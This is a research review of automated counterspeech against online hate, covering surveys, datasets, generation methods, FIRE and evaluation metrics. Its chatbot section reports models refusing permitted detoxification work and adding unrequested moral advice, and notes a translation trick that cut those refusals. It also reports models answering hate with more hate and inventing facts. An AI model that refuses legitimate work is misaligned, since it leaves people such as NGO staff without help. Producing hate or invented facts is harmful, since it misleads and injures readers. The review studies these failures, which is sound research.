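| Alsagheer and colleagues | Follows the steps of a systematic review, but names no databases or keywords | No total given | Most studies report benefits without robust evidence |
| Chung and colleagues | ACL Anthology, arXiv and Scopus, December 2022 | 90, from social and computer science | Results are mixed and hard to compare |
| Bonaldi and colleagues | The same three databases, 14 December 2023 | 43, from language processing | Measures of a good reply are limited, and software still needs human supervision |
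| Dinkar and colleagues | DBLP, a computer science bibliography, March 2025 | 74, from computer science | Researchers reuse a few datasets and seldom involve the people affected |

In order of search date, the surveys cover 90, 43 and 74 papers. The totals differ because the reviewers counted different things, not because the field shrank in 2023 and then recovered. Chung and colleagues covered ten years of work in several disciplines, searched for "counter-terrorism" as well as "counter-speech", and added 34 papers they already knew of that the search had missed. Bonaldi and colleagues started with 207 search results, removed 23 duplicates, and dropped more than three quarters of the rest, keeping only papers with a dataset or a method for classifying, selecting or generating replies. Dinkar and colleagues also accepted analyses of real conversations on social media, but left out surveys.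 They used Chung's keywords and added the spelling "counterspeech".

Counts from a single search are better evidence of growth, because the same rules apply to every year. The yearly totals that Bonaldi and colleagues plotted rise steadily. In the list that Dinkar and colleagues published, 39 of the 74 papers date from 2024 or the first months of 2025. Work on detection may have grown just as quickly, so these counts don't show that researchers have turned away from it.

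The reviews are also not fully independent. Gavin Abercrombie co-wrote the last three, and Yi-Ling Chung co-wrote two. Chung and Marco Guerini, another author of the 2024 guide, also helped to create CONAN, the dataset whose reuse worries Dinkar's team. They know the field well, but agreement among their reviews about its problems is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviews.

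### Evidence of effects and the gap between disciplines

Alsagheer and colleagues observe that people who build systems to generate replies to hate speech assume that any intervention does some good, and don't examine the comments before and after a reply. Only one of the studies in their review followed the effects over time.

The surveys explain a possible harm of counterspeech through reactance, the psychological theory that people who feel somebody is taking away a freedom become angry and try to reassert it. A user who sees a reply as an attack on free speech may therefore post more hate, or gather others to attack the person who replied. The theory makes this reaction plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

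One of their cases is the newspaper coverage of *The Rage and the Pride*, a book full of hostility to Muslims that the Italian writer Oriana Fallaci published after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two leading Italian newspapers, *Corriere della Sera* and *La Repubblica*, mentioned it in 74 articles in the first three months. The researcher who studied the controversy concluded that counterspeech had neither refuted the book nor led to agreement, and had made the debate more heated. The same researcher argued that the book couldn't have become an international bestseller without the controversy. A reply on a social network reaches far fewer people than a national newspaper, but it can also draw attention to a post that few people would otherwise have read.

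Alsagheer and colleagues also explain why the effect is hard to measure. To compare comments before and after a reply, researchers have to know that the later commenters had read it, but on most platforms they can only assume so. The team suggested using voice platforms such as Clubhouse, where people hear the conversation in order, and found that nobody had studied counterspeech there.

Their standard of evidence is uneven. They say a computer simulation proved that counterspeech can have a considerable impact, but a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions about how users behave. They also repeat the claim that counterspeech does not harm free expression, then warn a few pages later that some people experience it as a threat to their free expression.

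Chung and colleagues reviewed more studies and reached a more cautious conclusion. Counterspeech reduced hate or encouraged the people targeted in some studies, but provoked more hate in others. Chung and colleagues attribute the differences partly to who replied, whom the hate attacked and which strategy the reply used, and partly to the studies' methods. Some researchers counted likes, shares and clicks, some tracked whether perpetrators kept posting hate, and some used surveys or interviews to look for changes of attitude. A reply could succeed by one measure and fail by another. For example, a witty answer might get many likes without making the perpetrator less hateful.

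The studies also cover only part of social media. Eight took place on Twitter, six on Facebook, three on YouTube and one each on Reddit and Instagram. Chung and colleagues found none on TikTok, Weibo, Telegram or Discord. Islamophobia, Islamic extremism and racism were the most common subjects, and hate against immigrants and LGBTQ+ people was studied least.

Their review is the only one of the four to cover social and computer science in equal depth, and they found that the two fields rarely use each other's work. A social scientist might show volunteers a long text or a video, made by people, that criticises extremist propaganda and then measure their support for violence. A computer scientist might train a model on replies of a sentence or two and measure how closely its output resembles replies written by people. Neither experiment measures whether generated replies do any good. By December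 2022, Chung and colleagues knew of no study of how generated replies affect users on a real platform. Researchers have since begun to test this, as in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, a later paper listed by Dinkar and colleagues.

Some findings from social science do reach computer scientists. Bonaldi and colleagues, for example, advise them not to rely on correcting misinformation alone, because one experiment linked such corrections to greater acceptance of violence.

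Chung and colleagues recommend that programs only suggest replies for people to use. Because a detector can be wrong, they propose adjusting the tone of a reply to the detector's confidence, so doubtful cases would presumably get gentler replies. They also compare counterspeakers to Good Samaritans, whom the law in many countries protects if they try to help and make things worse. From this they infer that well-meant counterspeech, by people or machines, is better than doing nothing. The argument is weak because legal protection encourages people to help but is not evidence that the help works, and their own review includes studies in which replies led to more hate. They make clear that this part of the paper is their opinion, not a finding of the review.

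### The reuse of CONAN

CONAN, a dataset from 2019, contains hateful statements about Muslims paired with replies by NGO staff. Other researchers have since extended it to more targets, longer dialogues and replies that draw on background knowledge. Dinkar and colleagues found that close to half of the work they reviewed took its hate speech or replies from an existing dataset, and 66% of that work used a version of CONAN.

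Reuse may be more common than that, because some papers draw on several sources and the chart behind these figures counts 88 sources rather than 74 papers. Roughly two in three papers in the published list use an existing dataset for at least part of their material.

Dinkar and colleagues argue that shared data hasn't made counterspeech methods easier to compare, because the field has no agreed benchmark and no satisfactory measure of a good reply. Papers sometimes gave the same dataset different names, which made it hard to tell when two of them had used the same one.

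Reusing the same few thousand examples has drawbacks, however. Scores may reach a ceiling, after which they no longer distinguish better systems. The examples also become dated as hate speech moves on to new events and code words. And the main versions of CONAN appeared before most people used LLMs, so companies may have included them in the training data of later models. An LLM that produces an excellent reply to a statement from CONAN may be reproducing one that an NGO worker wrote. Dinkar and colleagues call this possibility speculative, and it is hard to check when companies don't publish their training data.

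Researchers have practical reasons to reuse data. Writing good replies takes time and skill, and one team reported hiring crowdworkers because it had no direct access to NGO staff. Counterspeech is also rare in general collections of posts. Bonaldi and colleagues list a dataset of 20,000 tweets with 116 examples of counterspeech and another of 27,494 Reddit entries with 220. A new team can instead download several thousand pairs from the CONAN family of datasets.

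As a result, the NGOs' influence is mostly indirect. Their staff wrote the early replies, but Dinkar and colleagues judged that only ten of the 74 papers had involved affected people or organisations in the research, and most of those had only consulted them. The researchers describe a decline in involvement since the early work, but their list of papers supports this only weakly. Six of the ten papers date from 2019 to 2022 and four from 2024, so involvement has fallen mainly as a share of a rapidly growing literature, from about 17% of papers before 2024 to about 10% since. With so few papers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

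Some papers use "expert" to mean NGO staff or professional translators, while others use it for people with a background in computer science or linguistics, who may never have answered a hateful post. In 26 of the papers, the researchers or other academics annotated or evaluated the replies. When a paper reports that "experts" preferred one system's replies, those experts may therefore just be the researchers' colleagues.

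### What the datasets leave out

About 43% of the papers in the review by Dinkar and colleagues don't mention which group the hate speech attacks. The omission is most common in papers that reuse data, even where the original dataset records the target. Most of the papers that do name the group don't use that information to design or test a system. The original CONAN dataset, for example, covers only hate against Muslims. A system trained on it might do well on those examples but fail to answer hate against disabled people, and readers would have no warning of this if the paper didn't name the target.

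Dinkar and colleagues also found no dataset that records whether a reply addresses the perpetrator, the target or the bystanders. Without this label, a developer can't easily train a program to write one reply that discourages the perpetrator and another that comforts the target. The datasets they examined also don't distinguish closely between forms of abuse such as dogpiling, in which many users attack one person at once. Discussions with NGOs that deal with abuse of women led the team to ask for these missing details. They contrast the lack of detail with the care that researchers now take to report the age, gender and education of their annotators.

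Bonaldi and colleagues found no work on designing replies for a particular kind of perpetrator, such as Italian neo-Nazis. They also found few studies of replies to implicit hate and only a handful of examples about people who belong to more than one minority, such as Black women.

### Languages, and a survey that joins the two tasks

The experiments that Chung and colleagues reviewed cover five languages: English, German, Swedish, Urdu and Arabic. Of the 20 datasets of replies that Bonaldi and colleagues list, 15 are entirely in English, and the other five add only French, Italian and Spanish. English is the only language on both lists, so in late 2023 a researcher who wanted both a dataset of replies and an experiment on their effects in the same language had to work in English.

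Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity try to widen the range. Like the guide by Bonaldi and colleagues, their guide to both detection and replies moves from task design to data to evaluation. They argue that these stages depend on one another. For example, a list of strategies that suits one culture will limit the replies that a program learns to write for another, and a poor measure of quality will hide the problem.

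They describe six datasets of replies, which add Basque, Hindi and Bengali to the languages already covered. Some of this data is translated. Translators made the dataset CONAN-EUS by correcting Basque and Spanish machine translations of the 6,654 English pairs in CONAN. Translation gives Basque researchers data quickly, but the hate speech is the same as in the original. Stereotypes differ between places, and Bonaldi and colleagues point out that even within Spanish a word can be an insult in one country and harmless in another. A dataset developed for Hindi and Indian English includes hate based on caste, which a translation of CONAN would not contain.

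Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity warn that translation may also lose the humour, empathy or politeness that a reply depends on, and they expect text generated directly in a language to suit its speakers better. One study found that direct generation worked better than translation for Basque, Italian and Spanish. In another, on Bengali and Hindi, programs trained on one language alone did best, although training on the related language helped.

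The case for treating detection and counterspeech together is strongest where a mistake in one carries over to the other. Some systems translate a post into English before classifying it. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity note that translation can turn sarcasm, coded words and local slurs into harmless text. The detector then misses the post, and a system like the one Adak and colleagues proposed would not reply to it.

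They also list 24 datasets for detecting hate speech, compared with the six of replies. One of the 24 covers 15 African languages, including Amharic, so a team could use it to train an Amharic detector, but none of the six contains replies in Amharic.

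## How replies are collected and generated

Datasets of replies are scarce in every language, mainly because people have to write the replies, and trained NGO staff need about eight minutes for each one. Researchers have therefore turned to cheaper sources, first social media users and paid crowdworkers, then language models. Each source has affected the replies that programs trained on the data generate.

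### Replies from social media and crowdworkers

The easiest replies to collect are those people have already posted. Researchers can crawl (automatically download) them from sites such as Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. In their guide, Bonaldi and colleagues rate crawling highly for quantity and variety, and the replies are real. But ordinary users don't follow counterspeech guidelines. In one crawled example, somebody answers a sexual taunt with a taunt about the other person's mother.

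Crawled data can also be lost. *CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of tweets and replies that soon lost more than 60% of its pairs, because its makers had distributed only the tweets' ID numbers and many of the tweets then disappeared from Twitter. Crawling the replies of NGO staff would also put the staff at risk, because they usually work undercover and a hostile reader could search for the text of a reply and find the account that posted it.

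*A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (Qian, Bethke and colleagues, 2019) pairs real hate speech with replies written by crowdworkers. The team searched for hateful keywords in ten Reddit forums and in a month of posts on Gab, a network that many users banned from Twitter had moved to. They then rebuilt the conversation around each match. Three crowdworkers read each conversation, marked the hateful posts and wrote a reply of up to 140 characters that might curb the hate. The team kept a reply only if its writer agreed with the majority about which posts were hateful.

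About 30% of the collected replies duplicated others. Many crowdworkers asked the user to stop using the offending word, or called the post racist or sexist. Some expressed sympathy before objecting, and others suggested something the user could do, such as reading about the Holocaust. Objecting to a word is quick and makes sense when the post contains a slur, but it doesn't help with a post like "Immigrants are thieves who live off the rest of us", which contains none.

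### Replies from NGO staff

Nichesourcing means having experts write the data. The CONAN team worked with three NGOs, in Britain, France and Italy, whose staff wrote both the hate speech and the replies, so that nobody could trace a reply to a real account. For each language, two NGO trainers wrote about 50 short, typical statements against Muslims. Groups of about 20 staff then met at their NGO's office and entered up to five replies to each statement in an online form. The sessions lasted three hours because a trial had shown that staff stopped writing effective replies after that. They had guidelines to avoid abuse, use credible evidence, think about the effect they wanted and be careful with sarcasm.

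The staff relied on facts much more than the crowdworkers did. In each language, presenting facts was the most common strategy, accounting for 37% to 47% of the labels, while denouncing accounted for 13% to 19%.

The usual figure for CONAN's size, about 15,000 pairs, is misleading because the staff wrote only 4,078 of them. Three assistants then tripled the number of pairs by writing two paraphrases of every hateful statement and attaching the existing replies to them. They also translated the French and Italian pairs into English. All the pairs come from 4,078 replies to about 250 hateful statements, which makes later researchers' heavy reuse of CONAN more worrying. The paraphrases also fit the replies a little less well. Annotators judged 74% of the paraphrased pairs they saw to be clearly connected, compared with 85% of the original pairs and 4% of random ones.

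### A model drafts and a person corrects

In *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) divided the work between an "author" and "reviewers" to get more replies from a few experts. The author is a language model that they fine-tuned on expert-written pairs of hate speech and reply, and it generates new pairs. The reviewers are people who approve, correct or discard each new pair.

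Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, turned this into a loop by adding the corrected pairs to the training data and fine-tuning the model again before each new round. Their dataset, Multi-Target CONAN, began with 880 pairs written by 20 NGO experts. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, then generated new pairs, and three interns who had trained for two weeks reviewed them. The table shows how a reviewer corrected one reply to a claim that transgender people want to rape children.

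| Part of the reply | GPT-2's draft | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "This is not true." | Unchanged |
| Who is worried | "Maybe they are worried" | "Maybe you should be worried" |
| What the worry is about | "because of the rise in hate crimes" | "about the rise in hate crimes against queers" |
| Evidence | "incidents of which are down to 28 percent, since 2014" | "incidents of which are almost doubled since 2014" |

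The draft is fluent but contradicts itself, since hate crimes cannot be both rising and falling. The reviewer had to replace a figure as well as improve the wording. The instructions required reviewers to check every fact.

The loop saved reviewers work. In the first round, they accepted 37% of the pairs, almost all after corrections. By the fourth, they accepted 61%, including 11% that needed no correction. But the drafts also became more repetitive, and hate speech against some groups almost disappeared from them. Reviewers noticed that the drafts that needed no correction were often short and predictable, such as "It's unfair to say this about an entire religion."

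Fanton and colleagues then tried to make the drafts more varied. They prompted the model with hateful statements from another dataset, told it which group to write about, or first trained it on 128,178 pairs of opposing arguments from the debate website Kialo. A fourth version combined all three methods. The drafts became more balanced across groups and less repetitive, but at most about 6% of any version's drafts needed no correction. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean that the model is repeating safe phrases.

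All of these datasets consist of single replies, but real arguments often continue. In *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering*, Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues (2022) built DIALOCONAN, a set of dialogues between a hater and an NGO worker. Two NGO workers with more than ten years' experience wrote 222 of the dialogues as examples. The team then tested 19 ways to make more, with people correcting the results. Seven methods joined existing pairs of hateful messages and replies into conversations, six paraphrased the replies, and six used language models to write whole dialogues.

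Correction effort is roughly the number of edits per word. Above 0.4, rewriting a text from scratch is about as easy as correcting it. The effort averaged 0.18 for joined pairs, 0.36 for paraphrases and 0.45 for dialogues written by language models. Reviewers also deleted 41% of the turns in the dialogues by language models. This poor result is partly explained by the training data for three of the six models, which contained only the 222 original dialogues. When the team added corrected dialogues to the training data, the share of deleted turns fell from 50% to 17% for one model.

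| Dataset | Source of the hate speech | Source of the replies | Size | Languages and groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, 2019 | Reddit and Gab users | Crowdworkers | 16,845 conversations, 29,388 different replies | English, many groups |
| CONAN, 2019 | NGO staff | NGO staff | 4,078 original pairs, about 15,000 with paraphrases and translations | English, French and Italian, Muslims only |
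| Multi-Target CONAN, 2021 | NGO staff and GPT-2, with corrections | NGO staff and GPT-2, with corrections | About 5,000 pairs | English, groups including Jews, migrants, women and disabled people |
| DIALOCONAN, 2022 | NGO staff and software, with corrections | NGO staff and software, with corrections | 3,059 dialogues, 16,625 turns | English, six groups |

Two teams had a language model write all the replies, without reviewers. Their datasets contain only 348 and 238 examples, although this method can in principle produce any number of replies with little effort. The replies vary little, and nobody corrects the model's mistakes before they enter the data. Bonaldi and colleagues advise against collecting replies this way.

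### Training a model on the replies

A language model writes a reply one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the hateful post and on the reply so far. Fine-tuning adjusts the model so that the replies in the dataset become as probable as possible. Qian and colleagues state the objective as:

maximise Σ log p(r | c), summed over all pairs (c, r) in the dataset

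Here c is the hateful conversation, r is the reply, and p(r | c) is the probability that the model would write exactly that reply to that conversation. It is the product of the probabilities of the words:

p(r | c) = p(word 1 | c) × p(word 2 | c, word 1) × p(word 3 | c, words 1 and 2) × …

Suppose the reply is "That is bigotry" and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.01. The probability of the whole reply is their product, 0.001. Training raises the probability of "bigotry" after "That is", which makes the whole reply more probable. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to calculate, without changing which replies are more probable.

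The training objective only makes the model's replies resemble those in the dataset, without taking account of the person who will read them. This favours stock phrases. If the model has learned little about a post, "Please do not use derogatory language", which fits nearly all posts, is a more probable reply than an argument about immigrants and taxes, which fits only a few.

A stock phrase can also be wrong for the post it answers. One model that Qian and colleagues trained answered a racist post by complaining about an insult to people with mental disabilities, though the post contained no such insult. Such insults were the most common kind of hate in the data, which the team suspected was why the model repeated the complaint so often.

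### Making replies fit the post

Qian and colleagues tried to correct this by training a model with a reward. After the model has written a reply, the training program scores it and makes high-scoring replies more probable. The score is:

reward = λ₁ log p(r | c) + λ₂ log p_back(c | r)

The first term is the same as before. The second comes from another model, which estimates the probability of the hateful conversation given the reply. "Please do not use derogatory language" fits almost any hateful conversation, so its second term is low. A reply about immigrants and taxes fits fewer conversations, so its second term is higher. The weights of the two terms are λ₁ and λ₂.

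Crowdworkers then chose the reply that seemed most likely to curb the hate. In the Gab conversations, they preferred the reward-trained model 42% of the time and the same network without the reward 22% of the time. On Reddit, where there were far fewer training replies, the two models did about equally well. When the options included human-written replies, the crowdworkers chose those at least 70% of the time. A reply that merely repeats the words of the post can also earn a high reward, because it makes the conversation easy to guess.

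Other researchers generate many replies and then select one. GPS, short for "generate, prune, select", generates a pool of candidates, discards the ungrammatical ones and picks the one that best fits the post. This method can select a good reply even if it isn't the model's most probable one, but the selected reply will still be bland if all the candidates are.

A program can also select from replies that people have written. The CONAN team tried this with 100 real hateful tweets, using shared words to find the closest match for each in their English data. Annotators agreed that 18% of the chosen replies were very relevant, or 27% when the search also used the paraphrased hate speech. The replies were safe because NGO staff had written them, but most didn't fit the tweet well.

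Developers can also control a reply's strategy or tone. Bonaldi and colleagues describe one system that adjusts politeness and emotion while avoiding toxic wording, and another that can write in any of five ways, such as with humour or as a question. This gives NGO staff a choice of replies, but somebody still has to choose the right strategy for the post. A polite reply also still needs an argument. For example, "I respect your feelings, but please be kind to immigrants" is as bland as the stock phrases.

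### Invented facts and accepted premises

Language models also invent facts. *Decoding Hate* (Piot and Parapar, 2025) reports a chatbot's answer to someone who resented the MOBO Awards, a British prize for music of Black origin. The chatbot replied that the name had nothing to do with Black origin and stood for "Mobile Original Beatbox Operator". A perpetrator who spots such a mistake can easily use it to discredit the whole reply.

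A common remedy is to retrieve facts before writing the reply. One system took key phrases from the hateful post, used them to choose sentences from Wikipedia and news articles, and gave those sentences to the model that wrote the reply. Another searched a collection of arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite others to change them. Retrieval makes a reply easier to check and can keep it up to date. It fails if the search finds poor or irrelevant material, and it does little against a post that only expresses disgust, because there is no claim to check.

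A factual reply can also accept the hateful premise. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity illustrate the strategy of presenting facts with a pair from CONAN. In it, an NGO worker answers the claim that Muslims invented the slave trade by saying that Muslims "inherited slavery and proceeded to improve conditions". This disputes the history but reads like a defence of slave owners. Models trained on such replies may learn to make the same concession.

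GPT-2 made a more obvious mistake in the work of Fanton and colleagues. It generated a hateful statement that called "muggleborns" violent. Muggleborns are wizards with non-magical parents in the Harry Potter books. Its reply to the statement began, "We do not say that muggleborns are less likely to commit crimes." GPT-2 treated a fictional group as real and left open whether its members were criminals.

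### Prompting without training

A large language model can also write counterspeech zero-shot, from instructions alone, or few-shot, with a few examples in the prompt. Neither method needs thousands of existing replies, which is most useful in languages that have none. Bonaldi and colleagues recommend clear instructions and a few examples. They cite two studies in which models without specific instructions defaulted to general strategies, such as denouncing the post or correcting it.

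How well prompting alone works depends on the model. *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) measured how often a system both recognised the type of hate and used a matching strategy. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did both for about 20% of posts with instructions alone and for 62% to 63% after fine-tuning. Larger models might need much less training.

### FIRE: classify, look up, then write

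Nath and colleagues designed their system, FIRE, around the idea that different kinds of hate need different replies. For example, a false claim should be answered with evidence, and a comparison of people to animals with a moral objection. FIRE sorts hate speech into five types: misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy theory, dehumanisation, and non-factual hate such as expressions of disgust.

The system relies on a new dataset of 4,784 hateful posts with replies. Six annotators labelled each post with its type, the group it attacks and the reasons for the label, and added a search query and evidence where applicable. They agreed closely on the type (kappa of about 0.92).

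FIRE handles a new post in three steps:

1. A small network compares the post with the training examples and finds the type whose closest examples resemble it most. If the nearest examples overall are of mixed types, it passes on examples from the two likeliest types.
2. A language model called the analyst reads the post and these examples. It names the group and the type of hate, gives its reasoning and writes a search query. If the type is misinformation, stereotype or conspiracy theory, a web search collects evidence.
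3. A second language model, the generator, writes the reply from the post, the analysis, the examples and any evidence.

For "Immigrants are thieves who live off the rest of us", the analyst would probably name immigrants as the group and stereotype as the type, and write a query about immigrants and crime or benefits. The generator could then cite what the search found. Both language models are copies of Qwen3 with only 1.7 billion parameters and need no fine-tuning. Nath and colleagues trained only the network in the first step.

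FIRE was compared with 28 alternatives. Four were systems built or adapted for replies: GPS, DialoGPT (a dialogue model), CoARL (which uses reward training) and HiPPrO (which controls several features of a reply at once). The other 24 were six general language models in four versions each: with instructions alone, with five examples, with a retrieved example and its evidence, and after fine-tuning.

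FIRE recognised the type of hate and matched the strategy to it in 70% of cases, compared with 63% for the best alternative. On an automatic measure of whether evidence supported a reply's claims, it scored 0.97 against 0.81. That comparison favours FIRE because most of the other systems had no evidence. FIRE scored 0.83 without its web search and 0.62 without the analyst, so identifying the post's claims seems to matter at least as much as the search.

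Nath and colleagues also had 30 annotators with relevant backgrounds rank FIRE's replies against those of three other systems. The table shows how often the annotators preferred FIRE's reply on each criterion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was the strongest of the other three.

| Compared with | Works as counterspeech on its own | Adequacy | Relevance to the post | Strength of argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
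| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| HiPPrO | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CoARL | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The margins are large, but annotators who weren't part of the exchange may not be able to judge a reply's effect. Because of cost and access, Nath and colleagues did not test FIRE against commercial models, so the result doesn't show that it beats the best systems available.

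Nath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two replies to the claim that no Muslims are compatible with any Western society. Llama's reply included the statement that "integration varies across countries", which they criticise for lending the stereotype some support. FIRE's reply named London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, as a counterexample and praised diversity. It was about three times as long as Llama's, which may have made it look better argued.

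FIRE's reply also has the fault it was supposed to avoid. Khan was born in London, but the reply presents him as a Muslim leader who "has integrated into Western societies". It disproves the claim about all Muslims but still treats him as someone who had to prove that he belonged. A web search can't correct this, because the reply's main fact is true.

Nath and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested FIRE only on English posts, a failed search can lead to a bad reply, and the annotators did not necessarily share the experiences of the groups under attack. They also did not study what happens in a conversation after FIRE replies.

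### Chatbots that answer hate or refuse to handle it

General-purpose chatbots also receive hateful messages, often without instructions to oppose them. Piot and Parapar sent more than 26,000 hateful statements to seven language models from 2023 and 2024 with no other instructions. Annotators then examined the answers to 100 statements from the CONAN datasets. The sample was harder than average because a classifier had flagged at least one model's answer to each statement as hateful.

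| Model | Counterspeech | More hate | Refusal | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 96% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Vicuna | 84% | 4% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 0% | 2% | 27% |
| LLaMA 3 | 22% | 55% | 0% | 23% |
| Mistral | 14% | 69% | 1% | 16% |
| Gemini Pro | 10% | 1% | 81% | 8% |
| LLaMA 2 | 1% | 80% | 0% | 19% |

The models' replies depended heavily on how the hate speech was worded. On a second dataset with more slurs, Gemini Pro refused only 28% of the time and answered with counterspeech 66% of the time. Vicuna, which had done well on the CONAN statements, gave hateful answers to 58% of the statements in the second dataset.

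Piot and Parapar changed the results far more by telling the models to answer with counterspeech. Annotators then classed all of LLaMA 2's answers to the CONAN sample as counterspeech, up from 1%, and 93% of Mistral's, up from 14%. The models could write counterspeech but rarely did so by default. When Piot and Parapar rewrote some of the hate speech in polite language, 5% of Mistral's answers endorsed it despite the instruction.

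The classifier that Piot and Parapar used for the full set of answers flagged 10% of LLaMA 2's answers to the CONAN sample as hateful, although the annotators had found no hate in any of them. HateCheck exposed the same mistake in other detectors. Such errors may have inflated the classifier's results for the full set, such as its finding that 68% of LLaMA 2's answers to the CONAN statements were hateful.

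Some models refuse to work with hate speech even when the user wants to make it less harmful. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the toxic wording from hateful and offensive posts while keeping the meaning. Refusal rates ranged from 3% to 32% depending on the model and dataset, counting unnecessary moral advice as a refusal.

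The refusals didn't affect all groups equally. Requests involving posts about nationality were refused at 1.63 times the overall rate, compared with 1.49 times for religion, 1.36 for political ideology, and only 0.81 for gender and sex. Swear words seemed to matter less than how toxic the post was overall. Another language model did most of the labelling, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Models may refuse requests for counterspeech less often than requests to rewrite hateful posts, because counterspeech opposes a post's message while rewriting keeps it. If they refused in the same pattern, though, NGO staff would lose the model's help most often with hate about nationality or religion, including the Islamophobia that CONAN covers. For the rewriting task, Im and colleagues cut refusals from 11.8% to 1.1% by translating the English posts into Chinese, having the model rewrite them in Chinese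 and translating the results back.

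## How generated replies are scored and rated

Researchers can generate far more replies than they can test on a live platform, so they start by judging the text. They compute automatic scores, use another language model to choose the better reply, or pay people to rate replies. These methods often give conflicting results, and none of them involves a person who has received a reply.

### Comparing a reply with a reference

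The standard automatic scores measure how closely a generated reply resembles a reference, usually a person's reply to the same post. *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2024) tested three of them, including BLEU and ROUGE-L. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the reply's words and short runs of words also occur in the reference, and it penalises replies that are too short. ROUGE-L, from text summarisation, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference.

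Suppose the hateful post is "Immigrants are thieves who live off the rest of us" and the 12-word reference is "Immigrants who work here pay tax on their wages, same as you". The table shows how two other replies score against this reference.

| Reply | Longest shared sequence | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Last month a nurse from Manila sat up all night with my father. You should have met her." | 1 word | 0.08 | 0 |
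| "Immigrants who work here pay no tax on their wages, unlike you." | 10 words | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The story about the nurse is a good answer, but the only word it has in common with the reference is "you". Its BLEU score is zero because BLEU multiplies the proportions of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, and no two-word sequence matches. The other reply supports the hateful post but scores far higher.

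BERTScore, the third score, compares meanings instead of spellings. It pairs each word with the word in the other text whose BERT vector is most similar, and averages the similarities. The story about the nurse would get some credit, since nursing is work. But the false reply would almost certainly still score higher, because it differs from the reference in only a few words.

Real replies vary just as much. Zubiaga and colleagues quote two NGO replies from CONAN to the claim that Muslims have nothing useful to add to "our culture". One lists money, expertise and tasty food, and the other describes the care that a Muslim gave the writer after surgery. The only words they share are "I", "the" and "to". Researchers can use several references for each post, but they can't collect every good answer. These three scores are also calculated without the hateful post, so they can't show whether a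 reply answers it.

Developers still use these scores. *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (2024), which introduced CoARL, acknowledges that a post can have many correct replies but still uses ROUGE and BERTScore among its measures. *Counterspeech the ultimate shield! Multi-Conditioned Counterspeech Generation through Attributed Prefix Learning* (Kumar, Bandhakavi and Chakraborty, 2025) reports ROUGE gains of about 2% to 3% for HiPPrO alongside human ratings. Gains this small are weak evidence of better quality, because a good reply can score 0.08.

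### Language models as judges

A language model can score a reply by reading it together with the hateful post. Zubiaga and colleagues used JudgeLM, a model trained on answers written by LLMs and on GPT-4's detailed judgements of them. They showed it a hateful statement with two replies and gave a point to the reply it scored higher, or half a point each for a tie. The nine sources of replies were four small language models, each with and without fine-tuning, and the CONAN datasets. Three people judged 720 pairs of replies to 20 statements in the same way.

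The team compared the rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. JudgeLM's ranking had a ρ of 0.88 with the human one. BERTScore was the best of the older scores, at 0.50. The JudgeLM figure may be too high, because the published ranking lists the datasets' own replies third in JudgeLM's order, but their points would put them sixth. Ranking all nine sources by points lowers ρ to about 0.70, still higher than BERTScore's.

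JudgeLM also made systematic mistakes. It gave the datasets' own replies about half as many points as people did, perhaps because it scored long, detailed replies higher while people preferred short, direct ones. It couldn't distinguish true statements from false ones, so an invented statistic could help a reply win. It also seemed to give higher scores to replies that opened with a refusal, such as an apology for being unable to help. Llama 2 Chat without fine-tuning often opened this way, and people ranked it eighth of the nine models.

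Other teams use classifiers to check whether a reply follows the strategy requested in the prompt. *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation* (Zheng, Ross and Magdy, 2026) trained such classifiers on 2,728 labelled replies, used them to rank six LLMs by how well each followed instructions, and compared the rankings with those of two experts.

A classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to how closely its ranking of the models matched the experts'. The classifier for pointing out hypocrisy had the lowest macro-F1, 0.64, but its ranking was close to the experts', while the empathy classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.81 and its ranking did not reliably match theirs. These results are uncertain because there were only six models to rank. Even a perfect classifier would only detect whether a reply used empathy, without showing whether empathy was the right choice.

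### Replies adapted to the conversation and the user

A generic system receives only the hateful post. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether replies improve when the model is also given the conversation and information about the person it is answering. The researchers registered their plan before the experiment, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

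The team took 128 toxic comments from five Reddit forums about US politics and had LLaMA2-13B, an older model, reply to each as a forum moderator. They tested 36 versions of the system. Some included up to two earlier messages from the conversation in the prompt, and some included ten of the user's past comments or a summary of the user's style and interests. Others used a model fine-tuned on Multi-Target CONAN, on the Reddit data collected by Qian and colleagues, or on ordinary political conversations from Reddit.

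Testing all 36 versions on people would have cost too much, so the team first ranked them with automatic measures, several of which relied on ROUGE. Relevance, for example, was the overlap between the reply and the toxic comment, so a reply could score well by repeating the comment. The team then chose the generic version and six others, some ranked high and some low, and picked 20 typical replies from each.

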